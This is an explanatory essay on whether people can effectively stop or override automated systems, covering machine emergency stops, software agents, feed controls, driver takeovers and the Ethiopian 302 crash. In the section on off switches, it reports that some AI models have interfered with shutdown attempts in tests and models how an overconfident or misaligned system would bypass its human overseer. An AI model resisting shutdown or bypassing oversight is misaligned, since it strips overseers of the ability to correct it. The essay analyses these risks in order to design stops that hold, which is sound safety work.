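IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the machine's power supply when someone presses the stop button. The definitions in the table follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the last column adds the main drawback of each category.

| Category | What happens to the power | Main drawback |
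|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | Moving parts may coast and raised parts may fall |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The stop relies on working controls for longer |
| 2 | It stays on throughout | A fault could set the machine moving again |

According to *Emergency stop considerations*, from a JVL motor manual, an emergency stop must be category 0 (cutting the power immediately) or category 1 (braking under power, then cutting it), depending on a risk assessment. A heavy grinding wheel might keep turning for a long time without power, so category 1 may well be safer. For a small motor with little momentum, category 0 is simpler.

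A Category 2 stop is more like a pause. OSHA describes robots that stand still while a person is in their area and resume automatically once the area is empty. The power stays on so that work can continue quickly, but the system has to monitor the standstill and trigger an immediate stop if the robot moves.

Cutting the power doesn't always produce a safe state. Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which gravity can pull down even after the compressed air supply has been safely shut off. ISO 13850 notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes or the magnets that hold a workpiece, may have to keep running during a stop. If the stop also cut power to those magnets, the workpiece would come loose and fly off.

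### Why a sensor often has to trigger the stop

How far away from a machine must a safeguard be for the stop to come in time? ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, deals with this question. It defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between a protective device and the hazard zone that keeps any part of the body from getting there before the danger has ceased. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

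S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches: 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for hands and arms.
- T is the time from the triggering of the safeguard until the risk is under control. If engineers measure it, they take the longest of ten measurements.
- D_DS is how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it reacts.
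- Z covers things like measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

In this example, a robot cell has a row of light beams across the entrance. Using invented times, the beams take 0.1 seconds to react, the control system another 0.1 and the robot 0.4 to stop, so T is 0.6 seconds. At the standard's speed of 1,600 mm per second, a person who walks in covers 1,600 × 0.6 = 960 mm before the robot stops. The example allows a fixed 850 mm for reach, about an arm's length. That figure comes from *Calculation formula for safety distance S in accordance with EN 999*, which follows an older version of the rules. With Z at zero, the beams have to be at least 960 + 850 = 1,810 mm from the danger.

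Suppose a colleague with a stop button watches the entrance in place of the beams, and needs 1.5 seconds to notice the intruder, decide and press the button. The table also gives the result of a US formula for robots from Rockford Systems' *Quick Reference Sheet Robot Safety*. The formula uses a speed of 63 inches per second and adds 48 inches for reach.

| | Light beams | Colleague with a button |
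|---|---|---|
| Detecting and triggering | 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Control system | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Robot comes to rest | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Total | 0.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Distance with the ISO walking speed | 1.81 m | 4.05 m |
| Distance with the US formula | 2.18 m | 4.42 m |

If the entrance is 1.81 m from the robot, the intruder's outstretched hand can reach the robot 0.6 seconds after they cross the line. The robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop after someone presses the button. This leaves the colleague 0.1 seconds to see what is happening, decide and press, which nobody can do. Even someone with very fast reflexes, who needed only half a second, would press the button 0.4 seconds too late.

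So the colleague has no causal power over this particular accident, even though the button works and they are paying attention. The people who choose where the entrance goes, how fast the robot moves and what triggers the stop do have power over it. The same button could help in a different accident, for example if a worker's sleeve gets caught and the robot slowly pulls it in.

The constants in these formulas are less reliable than they look. OSHA's basic rule for mechanical presses multiplies the stopping time by a hand speed of 63 inches (1.6 m) per second, so a press that stops in a quarter of a second needs a distance of more than 40 cm. *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) traces this speed to 1935. In the paper's simulated press experiment, the 95th percentile of hand speed was 1.51 m per second from a lower button but 2.83 m per second from the upper buttons.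 At the higher speed, a hand covers about 71 cm in a quarter of a second.

OSHA also acknowledges that its basic formula omits several factors, including the response times of the sensor and the control system. The American National Standards Institute's fuller formula adds those times, an allowance for variation in the brakes, and the distance a hand can get through the light curtain before it is detected. ISO describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience, but they don't cover running, jumping or falling, so a distance that is right for a worker walking towards the robot can be too short if the worker trips.

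### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm can usually stay stopped for as long as necessary, but an aircraft or a supply of insulin can't. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the collision the driver wants to avoid. In these cases, the operator needs a way to keep the process going without the faulty automation.

An operator has to do more in a takeover than in a stop. With a good emergency stop, the designer has already arranged the safe state, so the operator can step back and think. After a takeover, the operator has to reach a safe state and maintain it until the car is parked or the aircraft has landed. To do this, they need to know what the system was doing, the controls have to respond, and the automation has to disengage rather than counteract their inputs.

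The automation usually has to keep working while the person gets ready to take over. At 100 km/h a car covers almost 28 metres per second. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the road ahead and take the wheel, the car travels about 140 metres in the meantime, though takeover times measured in experiments vary a great deal. If the automation has failed completely, the driver may not have that much distance available, so something else must keep the car in its lane.

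Designers often add a degraded mode, in which the system does less but operates more safely. A car might slow down and pull over onto the hard shoulder. An insulin pump might stop adjusting the dose and deliver a fixed background rate. Neither state is perfectly safe, because the hard shoulder is a dangerous place to stay and a fixed rate doesn't respond to a sudden drop in blood sugar, but both give a person more time to act.

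Slowing an industrial robot down gives the person beside it time to intervene. In OSHA's manual, when someone has to work next to a live robot to program it, the robot runs in manual mode at no more than 250 mm per second. In one second, the arm moves at most 25 cm, an eighth of the distance it would cover at two metres per second. The person also holds a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright.

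The safe state can also depend on timing. Stopping the arm protects a worker in its path but can trap one it has already caught, so a designer has to consider what a stop would do at each stage of the task.

### Supervising machines that move by themselves

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies these ideas to autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that ensure essential safety functions without an operator constantly interacting with them. A driverless warehouse truck could be one. The regulation doesn't cover robotaxis because it excludes most road vehicles. It also excludes aircraft, seagoing ships and farm tractors covered by other EU rules.

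Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", through which a person receives information remotely and can give a few orders. The person, called the supervisor, doesn't have to watch all the time. The requirements are fairly specific:

- The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving.
- It must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
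- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- The machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is inactive.

The supervisor's powers are therefore deliberately narrow, and the supervisor can't freely drive the truck from an office. This seems sensible, since someone relying on a camera image could easily steer into a person outside the picture. The last requirement is weaker than it may appear, because it concerns whether the function is active, and the function can be active while the supervisor is away from the desk.

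The supervisor's remote actions, including the stop, must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Taken literally, this rule means that a supervisor whose camera fails also loses the remote stop. The regulation then relies on the machine itself. Its control system must perform the safety functions on its own even when someone gives orders remotely, and its protective devices must either remain fully effective or trigger a stop. That may keep people safe, but the protection doesn't come from the supervisor.

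The distance calculation shows why the machine must detect people itself rather than rely on a remote person to do it. Pilz's version of the formula for moving hazards adds the distance the machine covers. Suppose the warehouse truck travels at 1.5 m per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes to a halt in half a second. It travels 0.30 m before it starts braking and about 0.38 m while braking. A person walking towards it covers another 1.12 m in those 0.7 seconds. The truck must therefore detect the person at least 1.8 m away, before any allowance for reach or uncertainty. If a remote supervisor had to spot the person first and took 1.5 seconds, the distance would grow to about 6.4 m, which is longer than the distance between corners in many warehouse aisles.

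The regulation therefore requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed, protected zone, to detect nearby people and obstacles, or to do both if the risk calls for it. According to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*, the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. As of October 2026, manufacturers can prepare for the supervisory function but don't yet have to provide it.

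### Stopping and undoing software agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code, sending emails or placing orders. The machinery rules don't cover it, but it raises many of the same problems. Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent starts to pay forged invoices, and a clerk clicks "stop". The text on her screen stops moving, but several things may carry on:

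- A script that the agent started earlier is still running as a separate process.
- Forty payments are waiting in a queue for the evening.
- A second agent has already received a list of forged invoices to approve.
- The agent's access key to the bank account still works, and the script and the second agent can both use it.

The clerk has stopped the agent, but the rest of the process is still running. To stop it all, her click must end the running script, stop both agents, hold the queue and withdraw the access key. Withdrawing the key is probably the most valuable step because it also blocks processes that nobody remembered. It doesn't always take effect immediately, though, because some systems accept an access token until it expires.

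The stop also needs a latch. Many computer systems automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, which is useful for a web server but not for an agent that someone has just shut down. Under the logic of ISO 13850, no automatic restart, scheduled job or message from another agent should start the agent again until a person has looked at what happened and reset it.

The three stop categories carry over quite well to software agents. Ending every process and withdrawing all access at once resembles category 0. It is fast but may leave a job half done, for example when the agent has deleted files in one place but not yet copied them to another. Letting the current step finish and then withdrawing access resembles category 1. Pausing the agent with its access intact resembles category 2. This is fine for asking the agent a question but risky if someone may have hijacked it. A misbehaving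 agent shouldn't be in charge of its own orderly shutdown, so another program has to control the last step.

Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done, though. Some actions are easy to reverse. A database can discard changes that it hasn't made final, and a document store may keep old versions. Other actions can only be repaired. After a payment, the company can ask for its money back, but the recipient may have spent it. A few can be neither reversed nor repaired, such as sending an email that reveals a customer's medical records. Even a technically perfect rollback can do damage. If the clerk restores yesterday's database, she also deletes the orders her colleagues entered this morning.

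The calculation resembles the one for separation distance. If an agent takes r actions per second and T seconds pass between the first bad action and an effective stop, the agent takes about r × T actions in that time. At three payments per second and 20 seconds, that is 60 payments. The company can slow the agent down, stop it sooner, or hold every payment for a minute before sending it. With the one-minute delay, all 60 payments would still be in the queue when the stop takes effect, so the clerk could override them by cancelling them instead of having to reverse them after they were sent.

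A delay only helps if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends. A good forgery may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains three weeks later, and no company wants to hold every payment that long. When problems take this long to discover, limits set in advance are more useful, such as a maximum amount per day or a required phone call to confirm new bank details. An automatic stop, which *The Law of Stop* recommends in some cases, can also help.

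### When does a system have a reason to leave its stop working?

So far, the difficulty has been reaching everything that needs to stop, and nothing in the system has worked against the operator. But an AI system that plans ahead to achieve a goal might, unlike a metal press, work out that it is more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off. In tests, some recent AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

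In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know whether the human would want it. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Its only goal is to get the result with the highest expected value for the human, who knows more about that value than the robot does.

Some simple numbers show how the choice works. Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot just acts, the expected value is:

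0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone. The whole gain comes from the human blocking bad actions.

People make mistakes, so suppose the human blocks a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e.

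| Human error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

Waiting is better only if the human errs less than 40% of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The same rule holds whenever the payoffs are equal in size and the action is good with probability p of at least one half. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, where e is the human's error rate, so waiting is better whenever e is smaller than 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good would therefore defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

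That is fine if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good when the correct figure is 0.6, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. The overconfident robot therefore bypasses the human when the human would be most useful.

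The model also assumes that the robot aims at what the human wants. If a system had a different aim, the human's judgement would have no special value to it and a shutdown would just be an obstacle. The system would then lack this reason to leave the switch working, however careful and competent the human was.

A switch that works only while the system has an incentive to leave it working gives the operator unreliable causal power. The system can turn the switch into a pseudo-option, for example by acting before the operator can respond. It is safer to put the means of stopping outside the system's control, as machinery designers do when they give the emergency stop priority over every other function. For a software agent, a separate program would hold the access keys and be able to end the agent's processes. The agent must also be unable to change that program, which it may be able to do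 if it has administrator rights on the same computer.

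## Controlled experiments: controls without effect and controls that come too late

Keeping the off switch out of an agent's reach helps ensure the switch works. The operator may still be wrong about what it does or reach it too late. Researchers have studied both problems by giving people a control and varying what it does or how long they have to use it. Their participants were social media users, drivers in simulators and people who forecast test scores for a small bonus. None had the job of overseeing a system for someone else, so applying the results to oversight takes some care.

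### Sliders that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, used an interview study and an online study to test social media feed settings, some of which worked and some of which functioned at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. They often held themselves responsible when the feed didn't match what they expected, with random controls as well as working ones.

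This may be the more worrying result for oversight. Suppose an admissions officer notices that her corrections keep vanishing. If she assumes she filled in the form wrongly, she won't report a fault, and the pseudo-option can stay in place for years.

The effect on satisfaction has held up less well. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Vaccaro, put the original effect at about one point on a seven-point scale and tried to find out why a slider that does nothing would please users. People might expect the slider to improve the feed and therefore perceive an improvement. They might enjoy clicking, or like having a control even if they never use it. Or a shuffled feed might really be better because it brings up more surprising posts, in which case the greater satisfaction wouldn't be much of a placebo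 effect.

To separate these explanations, the team had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for one minute. Each participant got one of five versions at random:

- no setting, with posts in chronological order (66 people)
- no setting, with posts in random order (66)
- a slider that showed only posts of a chosen level of popularity (254)
- an identical slider that showed a random slice of the feed (226)
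- a button that swapped the first two threads and did nothing else (150)

Afterwards the participants rated their satisfaction and how in control they felt, and the five groups hardly differed. The largest gap in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points when converted to a seven-point scale, roughly an eighth of the original effect. One reason is that fewer than a third of the people with a slider touched it. Among those who used the placebo slider, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction also rose slightly. This fits the first explanation, that people see what they expect. A second round with 123 regular Twitter users, who browsed their own feeds, also produced only a small effect.

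Hsu and colleagues aren't certain why the original effect was so much larger, but they note that the earlier participants saw only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, even if popularity had nothing to do with which ones. The "placebo" may therefore have been useful in a way its label didn't suggest, but an overseer needs a control to have the labeled effect.

In the second round, people who had a slider but never moved it reported more control than people without one, but were no happier with the feed. Hsu and colleagues suspect that participants understood "I felt in control" in two ways. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. The first meaning is roughly what causal power means. Anyone who asks operators whether they feel in control should probably specify which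 meaning they intend.

A useless choice doesn't always create a feeling of control, either. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants on choices between functionally identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Having such a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. Vaccaro's dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), found that being able to appeal a content moderation decision did not make people see the system as fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, even though an appeal, unlike a placebo slider, can reverse a decision. People's impressions of a control can therefore be too favourable or too unfavourable, so they are weak evidence of what it does.

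### YouTube's feedback buttons

A useless feed slider does little harm in a one-minute experiment. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) investigated buttons that matter more, because people use them to get rid of videos that upset them. Ricks and McCrosky, who worked for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected data from 22,722 volunteers.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes an experiment with a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into five main groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth, pressing it sent nothing.

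This is a clever way to run the counterfactual test on a control that somebody else owns. People in every group could press the same button for the same reasons, and only chance determined whether YouTube received their feedback. Comparing people who complain about a video with people who don't would have shown little about the button, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. The fifth group's button was a pseudo-option, since pressing it sent no feedback to YouTube.

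The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. They counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar, for example if someone rejected a film about scary movie endings and then got one about scary opening scenes. Assistants judged about 40,000 pairs by hand, and the team trained a machine learning model to judge the rest. Even the most effective signal prevented less than half of the bad recommendations. Engadget gave the figures for each one:

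| Signal | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

So the buttons have some effect, but a weak one. In the fifth group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad, so around 23 of the next 1,000 recommendations resembled a given rejected video. If the 43% reduction applies to that rate, about 13 would remain even with the best button. Someone tired of a pop song can tolerate that, but someone trying to avoid war footage may not be able to, and for that person the button arguably fails the requirement of *sufficient* power.

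According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, a YouTube spokesperson replied that the researchers had misunderstood the tools, which act on a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic. This is fair, since Mozilla's measure of similarity was broader than what YouTube had in mind.

But the experiment also allows a test by YouTube's own standard. In the group whose button sent nothing, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the channel of the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button sent "don't recommend channel". The button therefore prevented roughly three quarters of these recommendations. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some viewers had given YouTube a reason to bring the channel back, for instance by watching one of its videos after a search, but considered this unlikely to explain all the remaining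 recommendations.

The researchers also had a separate group that didn't see the new button and could use only YouTube's own menus. This group submitted about 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 80 for people who had the button. The difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people submitted huge amounts of feedback. Without the heaviest users, the rates were 23 and 50, and the difference was significant. Making the control easier to reach more than doubled its use, but each press had the same weak effect as before. If a deployer reports that its operators now intervene twice as often, easier access to the control could be the whole explanation.

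### How much control do people want?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told participants exactly how much their control could do, which people in the previous experiments didn't know. The researchers wanted to know why people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even if the algorithms make smaller mistakes than people do.

Participants predicted real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants differed in how far they were allowed to change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

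In the first study, with 288 people in a laboratory, only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, 73% did. The second study, with 816 people online, reduced the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest permitted change | Share who chose the model | Change as a share of the model's typical error |
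|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 11% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 29% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 57% |

The last column divides each adjustment limit by the typical error of 17.5 percentiles. A person who can move a forecast by 10 percentiles can correct more than half of a typical error, while one who can move it by 2 can correct about a ninth. Yet the two options were almost equally popular. People wanted some control but didn't seem to care much about the amount.

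The third study, with 818 people online, measured satisfaction directly. Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely. Both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept the forecasts unchanged.

The finding is useful to a manager who wants staff to accept a new system, which is how Dietvorst and colleagues present it, but it is a problem for anyone who judges an override by asking operators whether they are happy with it. An admissions officer who could change a score by no more than two points might be just as content as a colleague who could replace it, yet an applicant whom the tool had marked down by twenty would be rejected even if she used her two points. Her satisfaction would show that she had some control, but finding out how much requires looking at what happens to the applicants.

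The participants, however, knew how much control they had and had to type out a sentence describing it, so nobody deceived them about it. They may have been reasonable to accept a weak control, because a slightly adjustable model still beat their own guesses. Dietvorst and colleagues tested only adjustments between 2 and 10 percentiles and say that people might react differently to 1 or to 20.

### Taking over from an automated car

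Everyone who used these sliders and forecasts could act at any time during the task, but drivers often can't. Many experiments put people in a simulated car that drives itself and then issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, distinguishes takeover time from time budget. The takeover time runs from the request until the person starts to drive manually. The time budget is how long the person has, and it needs to be at least as long as the takeover time.

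In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied 26 drivers in non-urgent situations, such as a planned exit from a motorway. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper until the system asked them to take over. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a press release from the researchers' own institution, the University of Southampton. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

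At 50 km/h, a typical speed limit in towns, a car covers 13.9 metres per second. The fastest takeover would therefore use up 26 metres of road and the slowest 357 metres. (The simulated cars were going much faster, at 70 mph, where the slowest takeover corresponds to about 800 metres. The conversion assumes that the same driver would take just as long at the lower speed.)

A takeover time of 25.7 seconds does not show that a driver would need that long in an emergency. The drivers were in no immediate danger, so they had every reason to finish the sentence they were reading, find a comfortable position and look around first. Eriksson and Stanton found that their drivers took substantially longer than those in earlier studies, most of which had involved urgent situations. Causal power depends on how long drivers would take when the situation is urgent, which relaxed takeovers do not measure.

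The researchers warn that if designers use the time budget from emergency studies, say seven seconds, for an ordinary handover, drivers may swerve, brake harshly or suddenly change lanes. Stanton also argues that designers should allow for the full range of takeover times, not only the average. If a car gives everyone the median time, half of the drivers will be too slow.

Experimenters gave drivers very different amounts of time to take over. In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck. The takeover request came 100 metres before the truck, at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), which left four seconds until impact. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* allowed five seconds before the critical location, and *Highly automated driving* allowed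 eight seconds to regain control. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, in which some drivers were allowed to sleep in a reclined seat, gave the longest time, 30 seconds. The warnings became more insistent during that time, and then the car stopped.

To stop before the truck, the driver has to start braking well before the four seconds are up. A car that brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 39 metres to stop from 90 km/h, so the driver has to start within the first 61 metres, which the car covers in 2.4 seconds. After that, only steering helps, and in this experiment there were other cars 50 metres apart in the neighbouring lane. At 50 km/h, the driver would have 6.3 seconds to start braking, almost four seconds more.

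Taking over in time isn't always enough, either. Some experiments record a takeover as soon as the driver presses a pedal, turns the wheel or pushes a button. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* discusses the next step, stabilisation, in which the driver has to resolve the dangerous situation and settle back into manual driving. It cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers braked but were unable to do anything else to prevent a collision. Their braking would count as a successful takeover, even though they had no power over the crash. The paper also cites researchers who found stabilisation almost impossible in some situations and recommended that the car stop itself without asking the driver first.

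This recommendation makes sense where the time budget is too short for practically everyone. It is less obvious what a car should do when only fast drivers would take over in time. The car in the sleep experiment avoids this dilemma by stopping if nobody responds, so a slow driver loses the chance to take over but doesn't crash. That only works if the car can still stop safely on its own, and a takeover request may mean that the car is already malfunctioning.

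### Real overrides and bad corrections

People can use a control badly even when it works and they have plenty of time. In their forecasting experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues knew how each student had actually ranked, so they could check whether people's changes improved the forecasts.

People who could change the model's forecasts mostly did not make them more accurate. In the first round of the third study, the researchers randomly assigned some people to accept the forecasts and let others change them freely. Those who could change them freely made significantly larger errors, though the difference was small and cost them only about a cent of their bonus on average.

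Participants then chose a method for a second round. The average errors were as follows:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Since people picked their own method, some of these differences may come from who picked which one. But chance determined whether a participant was offered limited or unlimited changes, and the groups offered limited changes also did better overall, so limiting how much people could interfere made the forecasts more accurate.

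For this task, overseers should probably have less power, because the participants saw only the same nine facts as the model and so had little to contribute. But Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks, and organisations often want a human overseer for this reason. For example, a radiologist may know that the hospital has just changed its scanner. With a limit on the size of her corrections, she could fix the tool's small mistakes, which matter least, but not the large ones.

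The first study also gives a hint of why overseers may fail to correct an error they have the power to correct. Some participants saw the model's forecast before making their own and could depart from it as much as they wanted. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for participants who didn't see the model's forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that those who saw it anchored on it.

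When this pull does harm, psychologists call it automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated output despite good reason to doubt it. In this experiment the pull helped because the model was better than most participants, and nobody who saw its forecasts first was off by more than 28 percentiles on average. The experiment didn't test unfair outputs. If the same pull applies to them, an admissions officer who sees a prejudiced score of 40 for an applicant she would have given 70 might raise it only to 55 and feel that she has done her job. A university could have her score each application before she sees the tool's result, but then she would have to read every file properly, and the university may have bought the tool to save that work.

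### Differences between a laboratory and a job

An experiment can isolate the effect of a control, which observing a workplace rarely does. Mozilla ran such an experiment on YouTube's buttons, and a university could run a similar one on its admissions tool. It could add invented applications with known errors to the pile, ask officers to correct them, then check which scores appear on the committee's list. Because the applicants don't exist, nobody would lose a place if a correction didn't reach the list.

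We can learn much less from these experiments about how often people would use a control at work, because participants have so little to lose by intervening. Participants in the online forecasting studies risked a bonus of 50 cents or a dollar. A clerk who rejects a recommendation may have to write a justification, fall behind on her quota and explain herself to a manager who paid a lot of money for the system. None of the experiments here included a boss who punishes people for intervening. Their results may therefore overestimate how readily operators override a system, although a clerk who cares about the claimant might also try harder than someone predicting strangers' maths scores.

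The workload is also unrealistic. Hsu and colleagues' participants used their feed for a minute, which is hardly long enough to discover that a slider does nothing and too short to show whether people would give up on it after a month. The forecasters in the first study each judged only 20 students. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got requests every 30 to 45 seconds, so they knew that another one was coming. A driver who hears the first request in six weeks, after two hours on an empty road, could well take longer. Drivers in a simulator also can't be hurt in a crash, and it is hard to know whether real fear would make them faster or clumsier.

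The most important difference is that in a laboratory, the experimenter decides whether a button works and makes sure that it behaves the same way for everyone in the group. When Dietvorst and colleagues let someone change a forecast by 10 percentiles, the change counted. At work, a supervisor can quietly reverse an operator's change, a software update can discard it, or a second system can act on the old number before the operator changes it. The operator may first learn of the problem from an accident.

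## Accident investigations: controls that did not change the outcome

After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct second by second what the operator did and how the machine responded. They can then work out why the operator didn't change the outcome. The operator may have had no control to use, used one that did nothing, had too little time, or not known that anyone needed to act. Each failure calls for a different repair, and one accident can involve several.

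### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Just after take-off, a sensor on the left side of the aircraft began to falsely indicate that the nose was pointing far too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

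Pilots call the setting of the stabiliser the trim. When the trim is right, the aircraft holds its attitude by itself. When it is wrong, the pilots have to push or pull constantly. The crew had four ways to counteract MCAS:

- They could pull back the control column, which moves a separate surface at the tail.
- They could press the electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser by motor and interrupt MCAS.
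- They could use two cut-out switches, which disconnect the motor from MCAS but also from the pilots' own trim switches.
- They could turn a wheel in the cockpit, which moves the stabiliser by hand.

The timeline follows the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The reading of 0.4 units comes from a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Lower numbers mean the stabiliser pushes the nose further down.

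| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor starts to give false readings | 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again | Down to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
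| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command | No movement |
| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the wheel | No useful movement |
| About 05:43:11 | The crew reconnect the motor and trim twice, very briefly | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | About 1 |

The cut-out switches worked. Five seconds after the crew used them, MCAS sent another nose-down command, but the stabiliser did not move. The flight recorder doesn't log the position of these switches, so the investigators inferred it from the fact that the command had no effect.

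But the switches also left the stabiliser about 2.5 units too far nose-down, with no motor to move it back. The crew had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank again when only one did. After about a minute, the first officer tried the wheel for roughly five seconds and told the captain it wasn't working.

The investigators tested how hard the wheel is to turn and described the results in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020). Magnis (2020), in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum, copied out the measurements from a test rig:

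| Condition | Force on the wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb | Easy |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | Manageable with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | Jerky, and 15 turns would be tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 lb | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |

The first officer had a harder task than anyone in these tests. He was also flying at 340 knots, but the stabiliser was about 2.5 units out of trim, and the rig couldn't simulate more than 1.5. One unit takes 15 turns of the wheel, so a full correction would have taken more than 37 turns. In a training simulator with a comparable trim error, pilots couldn't complete even one turn at 220 knots. BloombergQuint's *Ethiopia Says Boeing Pilot Training for Max Jet Was Inadequate* reports that tests in a Boeing simulator led to similar conclusions.

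The trim wheel wasn't broken, and it would have been a real option on a slower aircraft closer to its proper trim. At that speed and that far out of trim, it was practically a pseudo-option. Easing off the column would have reduced the load on the wheel but also let the nose drop, and the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield.

This also explains why the crew reconnected the motor, even though doing so allowed MCAS to activate again. Nothing else they had tried could move the stabiliser. But they trimmed nose-up only for an instant, and MCAS activated about five seconds after they stopped.

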